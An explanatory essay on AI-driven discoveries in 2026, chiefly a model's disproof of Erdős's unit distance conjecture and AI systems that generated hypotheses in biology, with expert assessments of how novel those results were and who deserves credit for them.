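In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 pairs. A square grid with unit spacing gives about 2n, because most points have four neighbours and each pair involves two points.

A grid has many more pairs of points at distance one if we pick a longer distance that occurs often, then shrink the grid until that distance equals one. A step of a across and b up has squared length a² + b². Eight steps have squared length 5, namely (1, 2), (2, 1) and the same steps with minus signs. Some longer distances occur far more often.

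| Squared length | Prime factors | Number of steps | The steps, ignoring order and signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 8 | (1, 2) |
| 65 | 5 × 13 | 16 | (1, 8), (4, 7) |
| 1105 | 5 × 13 × 17 | 32 | (4, 33), (9, 32), (12, 31), (23, 24) |

In a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 points, about 15.3 million pairs are √1105 apart, while only about 2 million pairs are immediate neighbours.

The primes in the table all have the form 4k + 1, and each new one doubles the number of steps. Gaussian integers help explain why. These are the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1, and each corresponds to a step of a across and b up. Primes of the form 4k + 1 split into two factors among these numbers. For example, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying one factor of 5 by one factor of 13 gives a step of squared length 65, such as (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i or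 (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i. Every further prime adds another choice between two factors, so t different primes give 4 × 2^t steps. The 4 appears because quarter turns take each step to four different directions.

Each doubling lengthens the step by a greater factor than the last, because it multiplies the squared length by the next, larger prime. Longer steps need a bigger grid. Erdős showed that the best grid gives about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant. As n grows, log log n also grows, though very slowly, so the c/log log n in the exponent shrinks towards zero.

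Erdős conjectured that no arrangement of points could do essentially better. For any fixed δ above zero, the number of pairs would be below n^(1 + δ) once n is large enough. The best proven upper limit, which dates from 1984, is about n^(4/3), well above the limit Erdős conjectured.

Mathematicians wanted to settle the conjecture. Erdős offered $500 for a proof or a disproof (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*). Noga Alon, a combinatorialist at Princeton, believes that every mathematician working in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem.

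### How the model disproved it

OpenAI (2026) describes the system as a general-purpose reasoning model, not one trained specifically for mathematics. OpenAI staff were testing it on a collection of Erdős problems. Nine outside mathematicians then checked the proof and wrote a simpler version. The steps below follow that version.

The first step is to replace the Gaussian integers with the whole numbers of a larger number field. You get a number field by adding roots such as i or √5 to the ordinary fractions. Its degree is the number of fractions needed to specify each number in it. Adding i gives degree 2, and adding √5 as well gives degree 4.

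Primes can split further in larger fields. The prime 101 equals (10 + i)(10 − i), which offers one choice between two factors. With √5 available it also equals (11 + 2√5)(11 − 2√5), and each of those factors splits in two once i is added, so there are now two choices. Adding √13, √17, √21 and √33 raises this to 32 choices, or about 4 billion combinations, all from one prime. (In large fields the factors are usually not numbers but "ideals", which multiply in much the same way.)

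Erdős had used more and more primes in a fixed field, whereas the model used a fixed set of primes in larger and larger fields, so it never had to use bigger primes.

The second step turns these numbers into points. A number in a large field has several versions, which come from changing the signs of the roots, as when 1 + √5 becomes 1 − √5. If we plotted one version of every whole number in the field, the points would fill the plane densely. The construction therefore uses only numbers whose versions all lie within a fixed distance of a chosen centre, and plots one version of each.

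The construction also needs many steps of length exactly one. Dividing a complex number by its conjugate always gives such a step. For example, (2 + i)/(2 − i) equals (3 + 4i)/5, which has length one because 3² + 4² = 5². The model used a type of field in which any number with length one in one version has length one in every version, so adding such a step to a point usually gives another point in the collection.

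If f is half the degree of the field, the number of points grows like A^f for some constant A, and if the construction works, the number of unit steps from each point grows like B^f for some constant B above 1. If A were 1,000 and B were 2, each point would have 2^f partners among n = 1,000^f points. That is about n^0.1 partners per point, because log 2 ÷ log 1,000 is about 0.1, so the total number of pairs is about n^1.1. The 0.1 doesn't depend on f, so it stays the same as n grows, which Erdős conjectured can't happen.

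The count could fail in two ways. First, a field's whole numbers usually become more thinly spread as its degree rises, which leaves too few points in the collection. The discriminant measures how thinly they are spread. Second, a combination of ideals may not correspond to an actual number. Ideals fall into classes, and dividing one combination by another gives a number only if both belong to the same class. If there are M combinations and h classes, some class contains at least M/h of the combinations, so the method works as long as h doesn't grow too fast. The discriminant also limits h, so keeping the discriminant small enough solves both problems.

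The last step is to find fields that do this. An infinite class field tower is an endless sequence of fields, each containing the one before, whose discriminants grow only exponentially with the degree. In the 1960s, Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed that such towers exist. Their test uses the generators of the tower's symmetry group (basic symmetries from which the rest follow) and its relations (equations the generators must satisfy). If the number of relations is at most a quarter of the square of the number of generators, the group is infinite and the tower never ends.

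In the example Alon and colleagues work through, the group has five generators. Requiring 101 to split completely in every field adds one relation, for a total of at most six. This is just below 5²/4 = 6.25, so the tower narrowly passes the test.

### From 10⁻³⁸ to 0.03

The model proved that some fixed δ above zero works but did not calculate one. The simplified proof gives δ ≈ 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸, which is so small mainly because the nine mathematicians wanted a short proof. One setting in the construction determines how many times each prime factor can be used, and they chose the lowest value that outweighs the losses. Tripling that value would have raised δ to about 2.6 × 10⁻²⁰.

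Will Sawin, a number theorist at Princeton and one of the nine, tightened every step and reached δ = 0.014114 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026). Others then searched for better settings by computer. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) mentions an independent result by Tseng with δ = 0.03158935. The upper limit corresponds to δ = 1/3, about ten times Tseng's value.

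Going by the leading terms of the formulas, Sawin's construction gives more unit distances than Erdős's grid only when n has around 10²¹ digits, so none of this helps anyone draw a picture with many unit distances.

### What was already known

Most of the ingredients had appeared in work on other problems.

| Ingredient | Earlier source | Job in the disproof |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points treated as Gaussian integers | A standard reading of Erdős's 1946 grid | The construction to generalise |
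| Infinite class field towers | Golod and Shafarevich | Keep the discriminant under control |
| High-dimensional lattices built from such towers | Lenstra, for codes; Litsyn and Tsfasman, for packing spheres | Supply the points |
| Sorting products of primes into classes | Ellenberg and Venkatesh, for class groups | Supply the unit steps |
| Making chosen primes split throughout a tower | Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna | Supply enough choices |

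The new step was to let the degree of the field grow without limit in a problem about the plane. High-dimensional lattices made sense for codes and sphere packings, which are naturally high-dimensional, but it was much less obvious that they would help with points in two dimensions.

How long the proof was waiting to be found depends on which version one considers. The model's version needed a large number of split primes and borrowed a weaker form of a fairly recent argument by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. After reading it, Sawin saw that one split prime is enough, and that follows from results of the 1960s. The sorting step is also elementary once someone thinks of it. A number theorist of the late 1960s could therefore have found the simpler proof, which makes the wait more than half a century.

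### Why nobody had found it

The nine mathematicians each added comments to the simplified proof. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, listed four things that had to coincide. A good mathematician had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős had repeatedly said was true, believe that other number fields were worth exploring, and know enough class field theory to recognise that the necessary fields exist.

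If 1,000 able people had worked on the problem over the years, and each of the other three conditions held independently for one in 20 of them, the expected number who met all four would be 0.125. These figures are invented but not unreasonable, and they would make it unsurprising that none of them found the proof.

Sawin explained why someone who did try number fields would probably have given up. The natural approach is to fix one larger field and collect more and more of its numbers, but every choice of field gives the same leading formula as Erdős's grid. A researcher who tried degree 4 and then degree 8 would have seen no improvement and concluded that the choice of field didn't matter. The gain appears only when the degree grows while the limit on the size of the numbers stays fixed.

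Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist who has since joined OpenAI, came close to this route when he briefly looked for a counterexample using fields of bounded degree. He thought of letting the degree grow, but called this "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. It requires choosing many settings at once, such as the size of the primes and how much they should split, and it is hard to intuit how they interact. He suggested that AI systems may have an advantage because they can work on such problems for longer without getting overwhelmed.

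Melanie Matchett Wood, another number theorist, believes that a group with the same expertise as the nine would have found a counterexample if they had looked for one for as long as they spent studying the model's proof. Tsimerman's experience counts slightly against this, since he had the right background and looked for a counterexample, though not for long. But without the model's proof, nobody had a reason to assemble such a group, and whoever did would have given it a large advantage by telling its members that a counterexample was worth looking for.

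Arul Shankar gave the model more credit, writing that current models "are capable of having original ingenious ideas, and then carrying them out to fruition". He also noted that number theorists often fix the primes and vary the field, though less often with a class field tower. His view is compatible with calling the proof a recombination, because the idea of combining old ingredients can itself be new.

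OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem* suggests how many approaches the model tried. In one early attempt, it took d arbitrary unit steps and plotted the sum of each subset of them. This gives n = 2^d points but only about ½ n log2 n pairs at unit distance, far fewer than the grid. It also tried powers of (3 + 4i)/5, grids over finite number systems, arguments about rigid frameworks and many other approaches before deciding that "number fields deserve a closer look". The document is a rewritten summary, so it may not faithfully record the search. But Shankar also reported that most of the model's thoughts went into building a counterexample, which people who believed Erdős's conjecture had little reason to try.

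Wood warned that the success doesn't show how often AI systems had produced incorrect proofs. She also complained that the model's paper did not properly cite closely related earlier work, much of which the model had presumably learned from.

### Measuring a proof by its hints

In his comments, the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed a way to measure how hard a proof is to find. The difficulty is roughly the length of the shortest string of hints, written in ones and zeros, that would let experts rebuild the proof.

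Experts who lack a short hint can try every possible string of that length, so length alone isn't enough. There are 2^k strings of k bits, so Gowers suggested a score of 2^k + t, where t is the time the experts need to rebuild the proof once they have the hints. Longer hints reduce t, but each extra bit doubles 2^k. If trying one string takes an hour, a proof that needs 10 bits of hints and 500 hours of work scores 1,024 + 500 = 1,524. A proof that needs 30 bits and the same amount of work scores over a billion.

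For the unit distance problem, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample. In principle this hint contains one bit of information, since the alternative is to look for a proof. But Gowers pointed out that it gives more information to people who are confident that the conjecture is true. If they thought the conjecture had a 5% chance of being false, the hint would give them log2(20), or about 4.3 bits.

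The second hint would lead experts back to Erdős's grid and the idea of generalising it. Gowers thought a mathematician could get from there to larger number fields without more help. Sawin added a third hint, to try fields of increasing degree while keeping the size of the primes bounded. He thought this hint would have helped a great deal but probably would not have reduced the rest to an exercise.

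Gowers's impression was that the whole string is fairly short. A related problem asks how few different distances n points can have. Gowers suspected that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution to it would need a longer string, because their proof relied on several surprising ideas with no obvious connection to the question. He admitted he was "speculating wildly".

The exponential part of the score suggests why a short string matters so much for AI. A system that can try a million ideas can do without a 20-bit hint, but it would have to try a trillion to do without a 40-bit hint. Searching faster or longer can therefore replace some insight, but each further bit doubles the number of ideas to try.

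Nobody can calculate the measure until the proof exists, and by then the hints look more natural than they would have beforehand. Tsimerman similarly wrote that it is tempting to declare a finished proof obvious. The measure also depends on which experts receive the hints. "Use an infinite class field tower" is a short hint for a number theorist but would mean little to many geometers.

### Royen's toothbrush proof

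People had made discoveries of this kind before AI. The Gaussian correlation inequality concerns random points that follow a bell curve in every direction, like darts scattered around a bullseye. If two shapes have no dents and are symmetric about the centre, such as a circle and a rectangle, the chance of a dart landing in both is at least the product of the chances of it landing in each. For example, if half the darts land in each shape, at least a quarter must land in the overlap.

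In 2014 Thomas Royen, a retired statistician who had worked in the pharmaceutical industry, proved the Gaussian correlation inequality. The newsletter Back of Mind tells the story in *it's in the literature*. While brushing his teeth, Royen realised that he could combine a couple of standard formulas from his field to prove a more general theorem, which included the inequality as a special case. Most people working on the problem had expected it to need difficult geometry, and they didn't know the formulas that medical statisticians used.

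The newsletter's writer suggests that language models produce mathematics in much the same way, by filling gaps between literatures that different people read. The unit distance proof is similar in one important respect, since most of the people who cared about the problem didn't know the tools. But Royen proved something experts already believed, and his formulas led to it fairly directly. The model had to reject the accepted answer and get a complicated construction to work, so its proof probably needed a longer string of hints.

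### Answers in forgotten papers

Some of the first Erdős problems that AI seemed to solve had already been solved in published papers. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price used a chatbot to attack problems that Bloom's website listed as open. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto posted a solution to Problem 333, which they believed was the first solution by a language model working alone. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. By 4 January, the pair had a solution to Problem 728, for which nobody could find an earlier proof.

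That month, a team led by Google DeepMind reported running the Gemini model on 700 problems that the website marked as open. They found four new solutions and nine old ones that people had forgotten. Searching old papers therefore settled more than twice as many problems as new reasoning did, but together they settled fewer than 2% of the list. In May, a second DeepMind team solved nine of 353 open problems for a few hundred dollars each.

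The forgotten solutions resemble Vosgerau's report on magnesium and migraine, which also sat almost unread until somebody searched for it. They are easier to use, however, because a valid proof can be used as printed, without the trial that a medical report still needs.

In *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (Gowers, 2026), a blog post from early May, Gowers wrote that mathematicians could at first laugh off the AI results as literature search, but that models were now finding easy arguments people had missed. When one of these arguments looked clever, it often turned out to have precedents. He added that a lot of good human mathematics also consists of combining existing knowledge and techniques.

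Gowers's own test was harder to classify. He asked ChatGPT how large the numbers in sets of k whole numbers must be allowed to get before such sets can produce every possible count of different sums. Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, had found constructions in which the numbers grow exponentially with k. In less than two hours, with no mathematical help from Gowers, the model found constructions in which they grow only like a power of k.

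Rajagopal explained that the model had replaced part of his construction with sets whose small sums almost never coincide. The rest of the proof closely followed his own. As in the unit distance proof, the model put a known tool to a new use. Mathematicians have known how to build such sets since the mid-20th century, but Rajagopal had never seen anyone use them for this purpose, and as far as he could tell the idea was "completely original".

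### What models are good at

By August 2026, OpenAI had announced ten more major results, and Gowers returned to the question in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026). He noticed that nearly all the most famous problems solved by AI had been settled by an example or a counterexample, not by a proof that something is always true. Besides the unit distance conjecture, these included the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a system of polynomial equations can be reversed, and the construction of a "non-sofic" group, which group theorists had sought for years.

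He doubted that models have a special talent for counterexamples. The line between an example and a theorem is blurred, because nearly every proof involves finding something, such as a useful intermediate statement. He thought it more likely that models are good at problems that reward wide knowledge and many attempts, and that some searches for examples are like that. This view got some support from the reactions of experts, who were often amazed at first but then decided that the approach wasn't very novel and that a suitable person could have found it with a small hint.

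In Gowers's experience, models seemed weaker at judging which lines of attack deserve more effort, an ability he called having a "nose". Suppose each step of a proof offers ten options. Trying every route to a depth of six steps takes a million attempts, which a computer can manage, but 15 steps takes 10¹⁵. A mathematician who can discard all but two options at each step has only 2¹⁵, or 32,768, routes to try over those 15 steps. Gowers found that ChatGPT would often report that it had reduced a problem to a narrower one, and would do this five times in a row without making progress. He thought models might soon acquire this judgement, although published proofs leave out the dead ends that models would need to learn from.

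djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a post from early December, tested the idea about counterexamples on a much larger sample. He ranked open problems by how often papers mentioned them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during the wave of AI results. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

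This is good evidence against the claim that AI mainly finds counterexamples, at least by the end of 2026. It is weaker evidence against Gowers's explanation, which was based on wide knowledge and many attempts and didn't depend on the form of the answer. He was also describing the most famous results up to early August, and most of the major results came later.

### Old tools or new theory

The later proofs may still combine existing tools, or models may have begun to build new theory. The essay *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) sorted the results into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques, with no separate category for new theory.

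The follow-ups to the unit distance proof fit that description, and people contributed a good deal to them. Four mathematicians, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about the sums and products of sets of real numbers. *The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (2026) began with its author's own plan to apply high-degree number fields to a third geometry problem, but it credits GPT-5.6 Pro with the "decisive new idea" that gave the best possible answer. Sawin found serious obstacles to extending the method to two of the most closely related problems, the one that Guth and Katz had nearly settled and the unit distance problem in three dimensions.

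On 6 October OpenAI released solutions to hundreds more problems. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected responses from mathematicians. One of them, Roman Sauer, has a favourite trick, borrowed from the study of dynamical systems, of replacing a geometric space with a different kind of object. He found this trick, along with two papers that build on it, in the solutions to two problems that he said "could not be farther apart". Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative". They are also clear cases of transfer, in which a model used his method where he had not thought to try it.

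The largest result is the hardest to classify. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's models had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026), the Lean community certified the proof within a day, but no human has read it through. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

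A computer can therefore confirm a proof before anyone knows what kind of discovery it is. Seventeen million lines could contain an important new theory or a very long series of known techniques. The unit distance proof was easy to classify because it was short enough for nine people to analyze and compare with earlier papers. Credit can be hard to settle even for shorter proofs. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, recall that OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, started a heated dispute over how much of it was due to human mathematicians.

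Daniel Litt, another of the nine, wrote in a February 2026 post that models proved results within existing frameworks but showed little sign of creating new ones, according to a summary by a reader of the Back of Mind newsletter. In his comments on the unit distance proof in May, Litt wrote that it is unusual for a well-known open problem to be solved by a clever argument without new theory. He added that many people in his own field, algebraic and arithmetic geometry, work on long research programmes instead of single problems, and that AI had so far had little effect there, though he did not expect that to last.

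By September, Litt saw much faster change, writing in *A beginning for mathematics* (2026) that AI systems were "autonomously resolving major open questions" and that he expected the trend to continue for another year. He had revised his estimate of which problems models can solve, but this doesn't answer his earlier doubt, because a model can solve a famous problem without creating a framework that other people can use.

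Gowers has proposed a test that comes closer to answering it. A proof would convince him if it surprised him as much as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, which is to find how many points one can choose in a certain kind of grid with no three in a line. That solution used a method unlike anything he had considered, improved enormously on previous results, and led to a burst of further work as others learned to use the method. The Riemann proof may contain such a method, but someone will have to extract it from the Lean code before other mathematicians can use it.

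## AI systems searching biology's papers and DNA databases

Unlike the unit distance proof, a hypothesis an AI system draws from biology's papers or databases usually needs a laboratory test. It is also harder to show that the hypothesis is new, because biologists often know things for years before publishing them.

Google's Co-Scientist, FutureHouse's Robin and a large group of agents at Anthropic have all produced results that laboratory work at least partly supported. In each case, it is hard to tell how much of the answer someone already knew.

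### How Co-Scientist works

Co-Scientist runs several agents on Google's Gemini language model, each with a different job (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*). A scientist describes a research goal in ordinary language and can add constraints, suggest ideas or criticise drafts. A Generation agent then writes hypotheses, drawing on a literature search and simulated debates between scientists. A Reflection agent reviews them, a Ranking agent compares them, and an Evolution agent rewrites the better ones. A fifth agent measures how similar the hypotheses are, and a sixth looks for general lessons in the results.

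The system ranks hypotheses with Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. The Ranking agent takes two hypotheses at a time, runs a debate on their merits and picks a winner, which gains rating points. In chess, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about 10 of 11 games. Across 203 research goals, the ratings of the best hypotheses kept rising the longer the system worked.

Those ratings are weak evidence of quality, because the judge is also a language model. A hypothesis can win by being more persuasive without being more likely to be true. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings aren't based on independent ground truth.

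Human experts' rankings were less impressive. Biomedical researchers set 11 research goals and ranked Co-Scientist's answers against those of three other models, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but random ordering would give 2.5. With so few goals, a system no better than the others would average 2.36 or better about four times in ten. Gottweis and colleagues put more weight on laboratory tests and agree that the expert survey was too small to support firm conclusions.

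### The phage-tail hypothesis

The best-known test concerned phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A typical phage has a head that holds its DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium and lets the DNA in. Some bacteria carry stretches of DNA called cf-PICIs, which can spread genes for antibiotic resistance. A cf-PICI makes its own heads but has to take its tails from phages. Since a given tail fits only certain bacteria, researchers were puzzled that cf-PICIs had spread across so many species.

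José Penadés's group at Imperial College London had found an explanation by experiment but had not yet published it. They put the question to Co-Scientist, and within two days its top-ranked hypothesis matched theirs. It proposed that cf-PICIs can use the tails of many different phages, which lets them enter many different bacteria. (Penadés is a co-author of Google's paper.)

Google's paper says that the system had only minimal background information, but that information contained much of the answer. *New Scientist* reported in 2025 that the researchers had given the system a 2023 paper by Penadés's group in *Cell Host & Microbe*, which showed that cf-PICIs spread by taking tails from phages. At the time, the group believed that an element could take tails only from a phage infecting the same cell. Their unpublished discovery was that it could also pick up tails outside the cell. Penadés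 told the magazine that everything had already been published, but in separate pieces.

The hypothesis was therefore a correct recombination of known facts, but the 2023 paper makes it a smaller achievement. A reader who knew that the elements take tails from phages, that tails determine which bacteria a phage can enter, and that the elements turn up in many species needed only one more step to reach it. The researchers had been slow to take that step because they assumed the elements had to acquire the tails inside one cell. The system may have succeeded partly because it gave that assumption little weight.

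The question was also a hint, because Penadés's group chose one they knew had an answer. Most open questions in microbiology can't be answered from existing papers, and nobody knows beforehand which ones can. The group could recognise the right answer as soon as they saw it. A laboratory that didn't already know the answer would have received the same hypothesis as one plausible idea on a list, and would have needed experiments to find out whether it was true.

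### Drugs for leukaemia and liver fibrosis

Co-Scientist also searched 2,300 approved drugs for ones that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Oncologists chose five of its 30 top-ranked candidates to test on cells in the laboratory, and three inhibited the cells. If the useful drugs were among those 30, the system supplied log2(2,300 ÷ 30), or about 6.3 bits of optimisation power, and the oncologists supplied another 2.6 bits by cutting the 30 to five.

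The strongest of the three was binimetinib, a melanoma drug, which worked on some leukaemia cells at concentrations as low as 2 nM. Doctors had already tried it in a mid-stage trial in patients whose leukaemia had returned or resisted treatment, and it had done little on its own. Co-Scientist proposed giving it as a first treatment instead. But in a later analysis, the system recommended it for frail patients who had already had many treatments, a group much like the patients in that trial.

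The researchers then asked for candidates that nobody had tested against this leukaemia, even in the laboratory. Experts picked three, and one, an experimental compound called KIRA6, inhibited the cells. The table shows how much KIRA6 was needed to halve each cell type's viability.

| Cell line | Type | KIRA6 needed (nM) |
|---|---|---|
| KG-1a | Leukaemia | 10 |
| NOMO-1 | Leukaemia | 144 |
| TK6 | Not leukaemia (control) | 180 |
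| HL-60 | Leukaemia | 870 |
| MOLM-13 | Leukaemia | 1,750 |

Gottweis and colleagues highlight the 18-fold gap between KG-1a and the control cells. But two of the four leukaemia lines were harder to kill than the control cells, MOLM-13 almost ten times harder. At best, KIRA6 might suit some subtypes of the disease. Co-Scientist rated the idea only moderately novel in its own review, because researchers had already explored the protein that KIRA6 blocks as a target in this leukaemia.

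Across both rounds, four of the eight single drugs worked in cells. Many cancer drugs kill leukaemia cells in a dish, so this success rate means little without knowing how many randomly chosen drugs would have done the same. The experts also helped choose the drugs. The system then proposed drug combinations, and the researchers tested seven. In MOLM-13 cells the drugs mostly strengthened each other's effects, while in KG-1a cells some weakened each other's effects.

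Co-Scientist suggested drug targets for liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue, among the proteins that switch genes on and off without changing the DNA sequence. Experts chose three, and the researchers tested drugs that act on them in organoids, small pieces of liver tissue grown in the laboratory. Drugs for two of the targets reduced scarring without poisoning the cells. One of these drugs, vorinostat, is already approved for a type of cancer.

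Gottweis and colleagues present this as an unexpected connection between cancer and liver disease. Steven O'Reilly, of the biotechnology company Alcyomics, told *New Scientist* that the drugs were already well known to counter fibrosis (scarring). Both descriptions could be fair, because a link that surprises cancer specialists may be familiar to people who study fibrosis.

### Robin and ripasudil

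FutureHouse, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, built Robin to do more than Co-Scientist. Robin proposes hypotheses from the literature, suggests experiments and analyses the results, while people do the laboratory work. *Robin* (2025) describes a search for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss.

The retinal pigment epithelium is a layer of cells behind the eye's light-sensing cells. It swallows and digests their worn-out parts, a process called phagocytosis, and it breaks down in the dry form of the disease. Robin suggested strengthening phagocytosis with drugs that inhibit ROCK, an enzyme that helps control the cell's internal skeleton. This suggestion has the same form as Swanson's fish-oil hypothesis, with ROCK inhibitors as A, phagocytosis as B and the disease as C.

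The idea of using a ROCK inhibitor came from published papers, but those papers didn't identify ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe as eye drops for glaucoma, as the one to use. Researchers tested compounds on cells in repeated rounds, and Robin used the results to choose what to try next. Ripasudil increased phagocytosis more than any other compound tested. Recombination therefore explains the idea of using a ROCK inhibitor but not the choice of drug, which depended on new data.

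FutureHouse's claim to novelty is narrow. Other researchers had already suggested ROCK inhibitors for wet macular degeneration, in which abnormal blood vessels grow beneath the retina. *Robin* claims only to be the first to propose using them in the dry form for their effect on phagocytosis. That claim would stand even if someone had earlier proposed them for the dry form for another reason. Adding such conditions makes a claim of priority safer but leaves less that is new.

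The experiments show that ripasudil changes how cells behave in a dish, but not whether it preserves patients' sight. Even if phagocytosis is the right target, the drug may have to be delivered differently, because glaucoma drops act mainly near the front of the eye and this disease damages the back. Ripasudil's record of use in patients would make a trial easier to start, as it did for baricitinib. The system's data-analysis agent also relied heavily on instructions written by experts, so the process was not fully automated.

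### A search through DNA databases

Co-Scientist and Robin started mainly from papers. In September 2026 Anthropic reported a search of raw DNA data that other scientists had collected and deposited in public databases. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says its language model, Claude, made the discovery with "only high-level direction from our scientists".

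The search was for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, the technical report by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, explains why they wanted a language model for this. Ordinary software looks for features specified in advance, so it misses oddities that nobody anticipated. A human expert can notice them but can't read billions of sequences.

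The databases contained 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026), the run used 949 agent sessions and took 21.5 hours. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that the agents gathered over 200,000 reverse transcriptases, picked out 3,500 candidate systems, and wrote reports on 20 of them for people to read.

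One agent examined the DNA beside a reverse transcriptase from a jumbo phage, a virus with an unusually large genome, and found a long row of evenly spaced repeats. *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, reports that the agent then compared the enzyme with known families, counted the repeats, searched the literature, and submitted the system for human review.

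Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It consists of the enzyme, a neighbouring gene whose role is unknown, and the array of repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long. Earlier studies had identified the enzyme, so only the combination could be new. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system in which repeated DNA alternates with short sequences that guide an enzyme to its target. Biologists turned CRISPR into a gene-editing tool.

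Anthropic's scientists then found in an experiment that when a phage carrying the system infected *Staphylococcus* bacteria, the array produced a set of separate short RNA molecules. The phage copies the repeats into RNA during an infection, which suggests that they have some use. But the team "have not shown that the RT [reverse transcriptase] is active", according to the technical report, and nobody has shown that the system edits genes. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026), a version of the announcement last updated on 28 October, still describes the function as unknown.

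CRISPR shows how much work may remain after someone notices a pattern in DNA. Japanese researchers noticed its repeats in 1987, but experiments showed only in 2007 that CRISPR protects bacteria against viruses, and the gene-editing tool followed in 2012. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, describes a widely shared post in which a biologist argued that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part. On that view, the discovery comes when somebody works out what the cluster does.

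The CRISPR pioneer Feng Zhang was more positive and called ART "genuinely intriguing". The two reactions are compatible, since a pattern can deserve further study before anyone knows what it means. The search is also hard to score in bits. Until this enzyme's function is known, nobody can say how many of the other 200,000 enzymes are at least as interesting.

### What Mestre's team already knew

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist who worked on these enzymes at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same system for four years. They first found the enzymes in jumbo phages in 2022 and nicknamed them "jumbotrons". They had known about the repeats for over a year but had not published. Recul reports that Mestre told CNN, "It is essentially the same finding". Sabah's *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026) reports that he also said in an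 interview that the overlap went beyond similar protein families to the same genes in the same viruses.

The team had also used Claude in their research. Mestre had discussed unpublished results with it, and extensions let it read some of his work, including project files on Google Drive and messages on Slack. He worried that Anthropic had used this information to train later models, but said he could not tell whether it had contributed to the result. He did not accuse the company of deliberately copying his work.

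Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog*. The first statement doesn't contradict anything Mestre said, since his team had not published. The other two are direct denials, but outsiders can't check them without access to Anthropic's training data and records.

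Reading a file during a conversation doesn't permanently change a language model. Mestre's results could have reached the agents only if Anthropic had trained a later model on them or somebody had supplied them during the search. There is no public evidence that either happened. The idea could also have spread through scientists talking to one another. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told *The New York Times* that "Many of us know about these systems", as Bot Mutiny reports.

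Mestre's objection to the phrase "autonomous discovery" is stronger. He said people had given Claude a narrow biological problem and a dataset that experts had already processed, so he would call the result AI-assisted science even if the agents had never had any of his information. Anthropic's documents differ on how much people did. The announcement says Anthropic's scientists were involved only in the first prompt and the laboratory work. The technical report says the search ran without human intervention, but that its authors directed a second phase of analysis in which Claude wrote and ran the code.

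A rough count supports Mestre's point. Going from 1.9 billion protein clusters to 200,000 reverse transcriptases narrowed the search by a factor of 9,500 (about 13.2 bits), and going from those 200,000 enzymes to 20 reports narrowed it by a factor of 10,000 (about 13.3 bits). The comparison is loose because a cluster isn't the same as an enzyme, but it suggests that choosing to look at reverse transcriptases narrowed the search about as much as the agents did afterwards. People made that choice because they knew the family had already produced useful tools.

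### Showing that an idea is new

A literature search can show that nobody has published an idea in recognisable words, but not that nobody has had it. Co-Scientist and the Claude agents both searched for earlier work, but such searches could not have found Mestre's jumbotrons or Penadés's experiments. Even published work can be missed, as Vosgerau's report on magnesium and migraine was for 15 years.

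An idea can also be absent from the literature because it is bad. Gottweis and colleagues found that when the Reflection agent could not search for papers, the system was more likely to produce hypotheses that seemed new but were implausible. A system rewarded only for novelty will therefore tend to propose ideas that experts have already rejected without writing down why.

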